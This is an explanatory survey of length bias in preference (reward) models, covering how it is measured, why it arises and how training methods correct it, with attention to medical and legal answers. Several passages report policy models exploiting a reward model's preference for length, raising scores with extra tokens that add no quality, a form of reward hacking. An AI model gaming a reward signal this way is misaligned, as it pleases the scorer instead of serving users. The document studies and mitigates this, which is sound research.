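# Length bias in preference models, and whether correcting it preserves expert judgements in medicine and law

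## What is a preference model, and what counts as length bias?

A preference model, also known as a reward model, takes a question and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers. They then use its scores to train chatbots and other language models, to pick the best of several drafts, or to compare systems. Length bias is a well-known fault in which the score changes with the length of the answer even when the extra words add nothing. Many preference models score long answers too high, and some newer ones score them too low. Correcting this is difficult because in some fields, including medicine and law, a good answer often has to be long.

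### From choices to scores

A preference model is trained on a large set of comparisons. In each one, a labeller reads a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and two answers, then marks the better answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. Labellers can also mark how much better one answer is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which makes ties impossible. Developers often reduce these finer marks to a plain A or B before training. Labellers can also rank more than two answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers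 to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

Not every pair comes from a paid labeller. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used three datasets: human choices between long answers to open questions, pairs of technical answers with different numbers of reader upvotes, and dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write the worse answer. In all three, the "chosen" answer is only the better of the two, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. If both answers give an incorrect drug dose, one is still labelled "chosen".

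To build the preference model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point makes it 0.73, and a lead of two points 0.88. The training loss for one pair is

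loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. So confident mistakes cost the most, and they pull hardest on the model's weights.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. More generally, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons determine the true scores only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer about income tax scores 3.1 and an answer about migraine scores 2.4, we therefore can't tell from the scores which answer is better. This undermines one of the common ways of measuring length bias.

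### What the scores are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. A policy model, which is the language model that writes the answers, produces an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and training shifts the policy model towards answers that score higher. Left alone, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

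score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much it counts.

Best-of-N selection needs no further training. The policy model writes N answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses N = 8, and other experiments use 64 or more.

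Direct preference optimisation trains the policy model on the pairs without a separate preference model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A preference model can still supply the labels. For example, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human choices on 8,000 pairs with choices based on their preference models' scores.

Researchers also compare language models by the scores a preference model gives their answers. They test the preference model itself by counting how often it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one in pairs that were not in its training data. Many evaluations instead use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. An LLM judge has no Bradley–Terry training on human choices, but it can also have a length bias.

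### A small bias, worked through

Suppose the shorter of two answers to a question is better, and a perfect preference model would score it 0.5 points higher. The longer answer has 200 extra words of padding, meaning text that adds nothing the reader needs. Another preference model scores the answers the same way, except that it adds 0.8 points for the padding, so it scores the longer answer 0.3 points higher.

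Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's scores give the longer answer a 0.57 probability of winning, when it should be 0.38. This error would barely affect a table of average accuracies, but best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin, so between these two it always picks the padded one.

Reinforcement learning can also enlarge the error. Lamparth and colleagues describe the ideal end point of this training, where each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1. With correct scores, the policy model would write the shorter answer about 148 times as often as the longer one, but with the biased scores it would write the longer one about 20 times as often as the shorter. Real training moves towards this end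 point but rarely reaches it.

### Three measurements under one name

In the strict sense, length bias is a change in score caused by length alone, while the answer's content and correctness stay the same. It can favour long answers or short ones. Published definitions are similar but not identical. Zhao and colleagues describe a preference for longer responses irrespective of their quality, which leaves out bias towards shorter ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, want length to make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, but they say explicitly that they are not asking for scores that ignore length everywhere. *CoLD* (2025), a method for models that grade mathematical reasoning, uses a causal diagram with one arrow from correctness to the score and another from length to the score, where length bias is only the effect of the second arrow.

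Researchers often report the easiest number to get, which is the correlation between score and length over all prompts together. This correlation can be positive even if length has no influence on the scores. "What is the capital of Peru?" draws short answers and "How does a mortgage work?" draws long ones, so if the mortgage answers happen to score higher as a group, longer answers will have higher scores overall. Bradley–Terry training also leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores open, so some of the correlation may reflect offsets between prompts, which don't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues note the same problem in a regression-based measure of how far scores depend on length, because shifting the scores prompt by prompt changes the measure but not the ideal policy model.

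Computing the correlation within one prompt, over many answers to the same question, removes the offsets. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and found average correlations of 0.72, 0.67 and 0.55 on their three datasets. The within-prompt correlation is also the relevant one for best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. But it doesn't show that the model rewards length itself. The longest of eight answers to a question about a medicine may well be the one that covers the most side effects, and Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate when it goes with more information.

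Length bias, as defined, can only be measured by changing a response's length while keeping everything else the same and seeing how the score changes. Fein and colleagues did a version of this with school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem, they used a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184), and a longer rewrite of the correct one (477). A preference model without length bias should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

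Their results let us compare all three measurements on the same five preference models. Each column uses different data (a general benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, sets of 64 answers to everyday instructions, and the mathematics problems), so the signs of the values are more informative than their sizes.

| Preference model | Correlation over all prompts | Correlation within one prompt | Picks the correct answer, concise | Picks the correct answer, verbose |
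|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

Over all prompts, all five models appear to favour long answers. Yet in four of them, making the correct answer longer lowered its chance of winning, by 25 percentage points in the AllenAI model. The pooled correlation alone would suggest penalising length in that model, which would make its actual fault worse. The older DeBERTa model has the classic bias towards long answers. On the mathematics, it does no better than chance unless the correct answer is also much longer.

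The mathematics test also fails to isolate the effect of padding. The rewriting instruction asked for more explanation and context, which some readers would welcome, and the small language model that did the rewriting may have introduced mistakes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address the related problem that language models cannot change one thing at a time. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the length of answers, it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If the original is short, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the result. They then compare the two rewrites, which have both had the same tidying. In one of their examples, a scrappy list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer rewrite scored 0.174, and the reshortened version scored 0.163, so only about a quarter of the apparent reward for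 length disappeared with the extra words.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive, whose output should hardly depend on length. As they selected the reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing "effect" of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On leading preference models of the time, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than the plain comparison, and they conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of careless measurement. That seems too strong in general, given the DeBERTa result above, but the findings are a good reason to distrust a bare correlation between length and score. The method also assumes that the tidying is the same in both directions and adds to the score independently of length.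 Lengthening an answer also usually means adding content, so the estimate can still mix the effect of extra words with the effect of extra content.

### Why medicine and law need the distinction

The extra words in a longer medical or legal answer are often conditions, warnings and reasons that an expert would want to see, whereas in casual conversation they can often be treated as padding with little loss. "Adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day" is correct, but a careful answer adds that people with an active stomach ulcer or in late pregnancy should not take it. "A spoken agreement can be binding" is also correct, but a client about to buy a house needs to know that in most US states a contract for the sale of land has to be in writing. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each word penalizes the warning and the exception as much as pleasantries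 of the same length.

The pairs alone cannot show which kind of length a preference model has learned to reward. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many scoring functions fit the same choices equally well, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look just like one that contributes to it. Telling them apart requires either an intervention on length or information from someone who knows the subject. Experts grade answers in one of three ways: by choosing between two answers, by rating an answer on a scale, or by using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that the answer meets or fails one by one. In a pairwise choice or a rating, the expert decides how much length should count, whereas with a rubric the expert gives credit for each listed item, however many words the answer spends on it.

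## Why do preference models come to reward longer answers?

In most of the data used to train preference models, the chosen answers are slightly longer than the rejected ones, partly because longer answers often contain more useful information. Length is also an easy pattern for a model to learn, and it helps most where the choices are otherwise hard to predict. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy model to produce whatever scores well, so a slight tendency in the data can lead to much longer answers. The evidence for each of these steps is fairly good, but it is less clear how much of the result is a bias, because people also prefer longer answers up to a point.

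### A slight skew in the training data

A simple way to check a dataset for length bias is to count how often the longer answer was preferred. If length had nothing to do with the choices, this would happen half the time. In their three datasets, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time for the open questions (WebGPT), 59.6% for the technical answers (Stack) and 63.1% for the machine-written dialogues (RLCD).

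Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, also found that chosen answers were generally longer across 14 preference datasets. They attribute this to human labellers liking detail, although a language model or a preference model labelled some of the datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers are consistently but modestly longer, and that length alone can't separate them from rejected ones.

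A preference dataset can be skewed towards longer answers even if no annotator prefers them. Of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, RLCD has the largest skew, yet no human chose between its answers. The skew arose because the language model that wrote the answers tended to write less when instructed to be unhelpful.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length bias as a problem of confounding. In its causal diagram, the question and the answer's content determine the true preference, and length is a nuisance feature that correlates with them. The correlation may arise because length and quality have a common cause, such as the instructions in RLCD, or because annotators lean towards longer answers. A preference model that relies partly on length still does well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because those pairs have the same skew. The mistake becomes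 visible only when the policy model writes answers unlike those in the dataset, such as very long ones that are no better.

### An easy pattern where quality is hard to predict

A rule that is right 56% of the time is useful mainly to a model that can't already tell good answers from bad ones, and Singhal and colleagues found that their preference models often couldn't. They ran five passes over the training data and, for each pair, averaged the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score over the last four. For most pairs this average was near zero, which means that the model never really learned to tell the two answers apart.

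Researchers grouped the pairs by the gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, then checked how often the chosen answer was longer. It was usually longer in pairs the model got confidently right and shorter in pairs it got confidently wrong. When the model strongly preferred one answer, it was therefore usually the longer one. A fairly small set of easy pairs may have had a disproportionate effect on what the model learned.

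The table collects their main results for the three datasets. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the preference model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score and length within one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
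| Share of the gain in score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT has the weakest length skew in its data but the strongest correlation between score and length, so the amount of skew doesn't determine how much the preference model relies on length. The preference model was also least accurate on WebGPT, which fits the idea that models rely more on length when other signals are weak. However, three datasets are too few to establish this, and RLCD doesn't fit the pattern well, since it has the highest accuracy of the three but a stronger correlation than Stack.

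The model that developers start from seems to matter as well. Shen and colleagues trained preference models on the same dialogue dataset, starting from three models of about the same size. The correlation between score and length was 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The comparison is rough because the scored answers may have differed too.

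### How much of the improvement was length?

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that reinforcement learning makes answers longer, but Singhal and colleagues were the first to study in depth how much of the apparent improvement was due to length. In each of three settings, they started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could already follow instructions. They trained a preference model on that setting's dataset, then used its scores to train the LLaMA model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores rose and the answers grew longer in all three settings, and on WebGPT the answers more than doubled in length.

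To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores within each group. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, scores should have risen among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the overall score rose by 0.82 points, but the average rise within groups was only 0.02. The overall and within-group rises were 0.94 and 0.25 on RLCD, and 0.89 and 0.48 on Stack. The within-group share may be larger on Stack partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length, which left less to gain from making them longer.

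The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, so few groups contained enough of both for a good comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the answers shorter. The share of the gain not explained by length was still only 15%. The method also counts every benefit of a longer answer as an effect of length, even when a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token one because it contains twice as many relevant facts.

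Next, they replaced the preference model with a reward that ignored content altogether:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Some policy models were trained on length alone, with a reward that peaked at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and fell as answers got shorter or longer. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models with the starting model on 500 held-out questions per setting. Models trained on preference scores won 58% of comparisons on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD, while those trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64%.

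Other results from the same experiment suggest that the simulated annotators did not simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the one trained on preference scores, and won almost as often. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model also gave longer answers (167 tokens) and a lower win rate (53%).

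Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages easy ways to add length, such as repetition, so the policy model learns to write more descriptive answers instead. If they are right, rewarding length can improve answers even when the judge gives no credit for length itself. Still, the trained preference models did no better than a word count in this test, even though they had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons.

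### The preference model or the training algorithm

Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed the growth in length as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the process at a time. Their changes to the algorithm were to increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model, discard very long answers during training, subtract points for length, and rescale the scores. Most of these changes gave shorter answers than standard PPO, but the answers were always longer than the starting model's, and the final scores were always lower than standard PPO's. Some runs failed to raise the score at all. Length still accounted for about the same share of the improvement.

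In one of these runs, rescaling the scores on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators still chose the shorter answers over those from standard PPO 49% of the time. The extra hundred or so tokens had raised the preference model's score but had no detectable effect on the annotators' choices.

Changing the preference data had a larger effect, at least on Stack. There the researchers removed pairs until the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy model trained on the new scores wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, so PPO does not make answers longer by itself. The model also won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO.

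They found further support in a preference model trained on choices about which answer was less harmful. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest answer, and PPO with these scores didn't make answers longer. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use PPO, made answers longer in all three original settings (from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, for example). Together these results indicate that the main cause of longer answers is what models learn from the choices.

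The size of the effect still depends on optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight skew in the preference data. Shen and colleagues saw this when they trained models to summarise. The summaries had an average length of 51 with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

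The correlation between score and length also poorly predicts how much reinforcement learning will lengthen answers. In Shen and colleagues' dialogue experiments, Alpaca's answers became 34% longer and BLOOMZ's only 2% longer, although the Alpaca preference model had the weaker correlation. The correlation is measured on existing answers, so it can't predict what kinds of high-scoring answers the policy model will learn to produce.

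### What later studies changed

Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, reports a preference model's scores for five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between score and length across all prompts was 0.31, though pooling prompts can overstate or understate the relationship. As described earlier, Reber and colleagues also found much smaller effects after rewriting answers twice, and Fein and colleagues found newer models that give longer answers lower scores.

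*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison with human choices. The researchers used Reber and colleagues' double rewrite to make short and long versions of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The study tested list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness the same way, with four preference models and three LLM judges. The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the preference models' choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the feature, compared with −0.12 for the human choices. The models had therefore learned to reward these features more than people do.

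A 60% preference for length is modest, and it may be a preference for added detail rather than padding. In the researchers' example, the short answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long version is clumsy, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and a reader could reasonably want some of those details.

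A study by Hu and colleagues suggests that preference training can teach more than length, which qualifies the conclusion that the improvement is nearly all length. They compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 language model before and after direct preference optimisation, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the optimised models' win rates against a fixed set of reference answers rose by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points. When the reference answers were similar in length to the model's own, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points, so between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained. This isn't directly comparable with Singhal and colleagues' result, which measured gains in a preference model's score.

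### Length or information?

Hu and colleagues also question whether length is the right explanation at all. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is how much information the answer adds given the question, measured by conditional entropy. It usually grows with length, so on this view longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

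To test the first part, they had GPT-4 answer 805 everyday instructions in several different ways while keeping the information mass about the same. GPT-4 also judged each version against its ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no difference. One version repeated the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and it won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, as did biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic ones. Telling GPT-4 to be logical or relevant raised the win rate.

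For the second part, the researchers asked GPT-4 for either a brief answer or a detailed one. When GPT-4 compared these with the ordinary answers, it preferred the brief ones 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%. Given the same comparisons, 25 people who work on language models or in related jobs chose the brief answers even less often, 11% of the time, and the detailed ones 62%.

In a further test, Hu and colleagues varied length by asking GPT-4 for answers within set word ranges. They compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

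| Average length (words) | Win rate against ordinary answers | Information measure |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 21% | 0.506 |
| 355 | 47% | 0.576 |
| 541 | 63% | 0.605 |
| 708 | 71% | 0.622 |
| 913 | 67% | 0.635 |

The win rate rises with answer length up to about 700 words and then falls, while the information measure continues to rise. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to very long answers becoming less consistent and so less desirable. That may be true, but the theory is weak here because they don't measure desirability separately, so they can attribute any defeat of a longer answer to lower desirability. The formula is an assumption that fits their results, and other formulas might fit equally well.

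Even so, the tripled answer is important evidence. If GPT-4 rewarded length as such, repetition should have helped. Instead, the test shows a penalty for extra length, in the strict sense of length bias. But word-for-word repetition is a crude kind of padding that any judge would notice. GPT-4 was also acting as an LLM judge here, and a preference model trained on human choices could react differently.

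Hu and colleagues scored the brief, ordinary and detailed answers with ten preference models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the brief ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues present this ranking as a sign of length bias, but under their own theory a preference model without that bias could produce it too, because the human readers ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order.

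An answer can also include information the reader doesn't need. For example, an answer about the safe dose of ibuprofen could include the drug's history, the chemistry of how it works and a list of brand names, none of which would help the person decide how much to take. A preference model that rewards these extra facts is rewarding the wrong thing, even though they aren't empty words.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a lengthy discussion of context and language, while the human readers preferred a much shorter answer. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured excess length in answers from 76 chatbots. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for the capital of Australia, and counted the characters each chatbot wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer.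 The median excess differed about tenfold between chatbots. The researchers suspect preference training is one cause, but they didn't compare the same models before and after it, so they can't tell how much it contributed.

### How people treat longer answers

Hu and colleagues' readers compared answers to mostly everyday instructions. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark and a training dataset for preference models with 29 professional annotators working in Chinese, all of whom had bachelor's degrees. The annotators compared three answers at a time for each prompt and could use any tools to check facts. They tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, but Wen and colleagues add that neither tendency was very strong.

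GPT-4o also favoured moderately longer answers. The average lengths in the dataset show a clear difference between the human and the machine labels:

| Source of the choices | Chosen answers (characters) | Rejected answers (characters) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, benchmark with public prompts | 438 | 454 | −4% |
| People, benchmark with real user prompts | 437 | 446 | −2% |
| People, training data | 440 | 433 | +2% |
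| GPT-4o, training data | 458 | 394 | +16% |

The two sets of training labels cover different numbers of prompts (about 3,300 for people and 27,900 for GPT-4o), so the comparison is imperfect. But the gap is large, and it suggests that developers who replace human labels with a language model's may add a length skew that careful annotators wouldn't have produced.

Averages of human preferences can also hide the effect of length. If annotators choose the slightly longer answer in many pairs and reject the much longer one in a few, the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers can be close to zero even though the annotators care about length. A correction that assumes a constant reward per word would misrepresent their preferences for both small and large differences in length.

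### Laziness, real information, or a stronger author?

There are at least three ways to explain why chosen answers are longer, and each would call for a different remedy.

One possible explanation is that annotators are lazy, since it is quicker to see which answer is longer than to check which is correct. If this were the main cause, careful annotators should show little preference for length, and hurried ones should prefer the longer answer even more as the gap grows. Wen and colleagues' annotators made about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or roughly 12 minutes for each. Two people labelled every prompt independently, and later reviewers checked a share of the results. The annotators still favoured moderately longer answers, though they disfavoured very long ones. Laziness doesn't explain GPT-4o's labels either, or the skew in RLCD, which used no annotators. It may well contribute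 in crowdsourced data, but none of these studies gave the same pairs to hurried and careful annotators, which would be a proper test.

A second explanation is that stronger language models write answers that are both longer and better. People would choose the better answers, and the preference model would learn to reward their length. Something like this clearly happened in RLCD, where the instruction to be helpful or unhelpful affected both quality and length. But the explanation is incomplete. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 wrote both the brief and the detailed answers, and people still strongly preferred the detailed ones. The answers behind Singhal and colleagues' within-prompt correlations also came from a single model, so differences between the models writing the answers can't explain why the longer ones scored higher, only how the preference model could have learned to reward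 length.

Balancing the data, so that the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer, also gave very different results in the three settings. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length barely changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62, probably because the preference model had learned other features of a helpful reply that tend to come with length. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. This suggests the original model had learned little apart from length, although the model trained on balanced data also had fewer pairs to learn from.

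The remaining explanation, that longer answers contain more real information, is the best supported one for the human choices. People preferred detailed answers to brief ones from the same author, and Wen and colleagues' annotators liked extra length only up to a point, which is consistent with looking for useful content. But it explains the preference models less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models rewarded surface features more than people did. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning added about a hundred tokens that raised the score without making the answers any more likely to win. The human preference for longer answers seems mostly reasonable, and the bias arises when a preference model also rewards extra length that doesn't help.

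## How can training keep a model from learning length?

Developers can reduce length bias by changing the pairs that a preference model learns from, or by changing the loss that training minimises. The model's scores then usually depend less on length, and policy models trained on those scores usually write shorter answers. But the methods from 2023 and 2024 have done less well in newer comparisons. Several methods also push scores towards independence from length, which is right only if answer quality doesn't depend on length either, an assumption that suits casual chat better than medicine or law.

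### Balancing the pairs

The most direct approach is to make length useless as a clue. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe how they did this for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, using about 222,000 human comparisons. For each pair they calculated the difference in tokens,

d = |length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer|

and put pairs with similar values of d into the same bucket. Within each bucket they evened out the number of pairs in which the longer answer had won and the number in which it had lost.

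The buckets matter because length can still predict which answer wins when the data are balanced overall. Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 pairs that differ by 300 tokens, and 30 of 100 pairs that differ by 20 tokens. It wins half of the 200 pairs. But a preference model could lower its loss by adding a little to the score for every token, because it would gain more on the large differences than it lost on the small ones. Balancing each bucket separately prevents this. Hou and colleagues add that narrower buckets remove more of the bias.

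They didn't train a preference model on the unbalanced pairs, so nobody can tell how much the balancing helped. Their larger, 32-billion-parameter preference model agreed with carefully checked human choices on 65% of test pairs. PPO with these models lengthened the larger policy model's answers from 306 to 380 tokens and shortened the smaller one's from 255 to 237. Direct preference optimisation lengthened both, to 411 and 428 tokens respectively. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since human judges preferred the larger model's answers after PPO in 30% of comparisons and its earlier answers in 15%, with ties in the rest.

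Balancing can also leave a model with little to learn from. When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, as described earlier, accuracy fell almost to chance.

### A separate score for length

Other methods keep all the pairs and add a second score during training that can account for length, so that the main score doesn't have to. In a method called product of experts, Shen and colleagues train two preference models together. The main expert has about 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input. They reason that small, fast-learning models tend to pick up simple patterns, and that the noise obscures an answer's meaning but not its length.

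Training multiplies the outputs of the two experts. In Bradley–Terry terms, this adds up their leads:

P(A beats B) = σ(main expert's lead for A + bias-only expert's lead for A)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the main expert is undecided and the bias-only expert gives the longer answer a lead of 2. If the labeller chose the longer answer, the combined probability of that choice is already 0.88, and training has little left to correct. If the labeller chose the shorter answer, the probability is only 0.12, and the pull on the main expert is about seven times as strong. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that length can't explain. Developers discard the bias-only expert after training and use the main expert's scores for PPO.

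Shen and colleagues tested this on a public dialogue dataset. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, and by less for LLaMA (to 0.22) and Alpaca (to 0.15). After PPO, Alpaca's answers averaged 586 in length, compared with 689 when a standard preference model supplied the scores. Human judges gave the new answers a 57% win rate against the standard ones, counting ties as half, but they judged only a limited number of samples.

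Nothing in this design refers to length, so the bias-only expert can learn any simple pattern. With BLOOMZ, it picked the chosen answer in 66.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. A rule based only on length would be unlikely to do so well on this dataset, because chosen answers are only slightly longer on average. The bias-only expert, which developers discard, has probably learned something about content too.

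Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, target length explicitly. Their preference model has two heads, which are small final layers that read the same internal state and each produce a score. The ordinary preference loss applies to the sum of the two scores. An extra loss separates them:

length loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. Another term penalises overlap between the weights of the quality and length heads. The researchers also fix the size of the weights, because a quality head with all its weights at zero would otherwise satisfy both terms while measuring nothing. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

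On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03. Overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard preference model. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

Even with almost no correlation between length and score, the model was right less than half the time when people had preferred the shorter answer. One likely reason is that ODIN calculates the correlation over a batch of answers to many prompts. That correlation can be zero even when longer answers to the same prompt score higher.

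Chen and colleagues also trained policy models with ODIN and compared them with models trained on standard scores, including some with a direct length penalty. GPT-4 rated the best ODIN models higher at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to those of models with similar average lengths. The students' guidelines listed "Efficiency and Brevity" among the criteria, which would be a questionable criterion for judging a legal opinion.

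A simpler version of the same idea appears in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), which balances the pairs by length and then models the total score as

total score = quality score + ρ × length

The linear length term is meant to account for the labellers' preference for longer answers, so that the quality score captures only the rest. With a single ρ, each extra word adds the same amount to the reward, which doesn't match the choices Wen and colleagues' annotators made.

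### A length term in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate preference model to correct. Instead, it uses an implicit score: β times the logarithm of an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual reinforcement learning objective and charge a price α for each token:

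score − α × length − β × (distance from the starting model)

They work out the ideal policy model for this objective and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the ordinary loss with one addition:

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where s is the implicit score. At α = 0.01, one of the values in their experiments, a difference of 100 tokens adds or subtracts one point. When training starts and the implicit scores are equal, a pair with a chosen answer 100 tokens shorter than the rejected one pulls on the model about 2.7 times as hard as a pair with a chosen answer 100 tokens longer. The added term works much like the bias-only expert, except that the developer sets its strength in advance.

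Park and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers averaged 80 tokens against 76 for rejected ones in the dialogues, and 38 against 35 in the summaries. Despite these small differences, standard direct preference optimisation made the model's answers about twice as long. With the length term, answers stayed much closer to their original length.

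GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each trained model with the answers people had chosen. At the same β, the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. Among models that wrote answers of similar length, the length term raised the win rate by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries. Without the term, a model had to stay close to its starting point to keep its answers that short, so it could change less in other ways.

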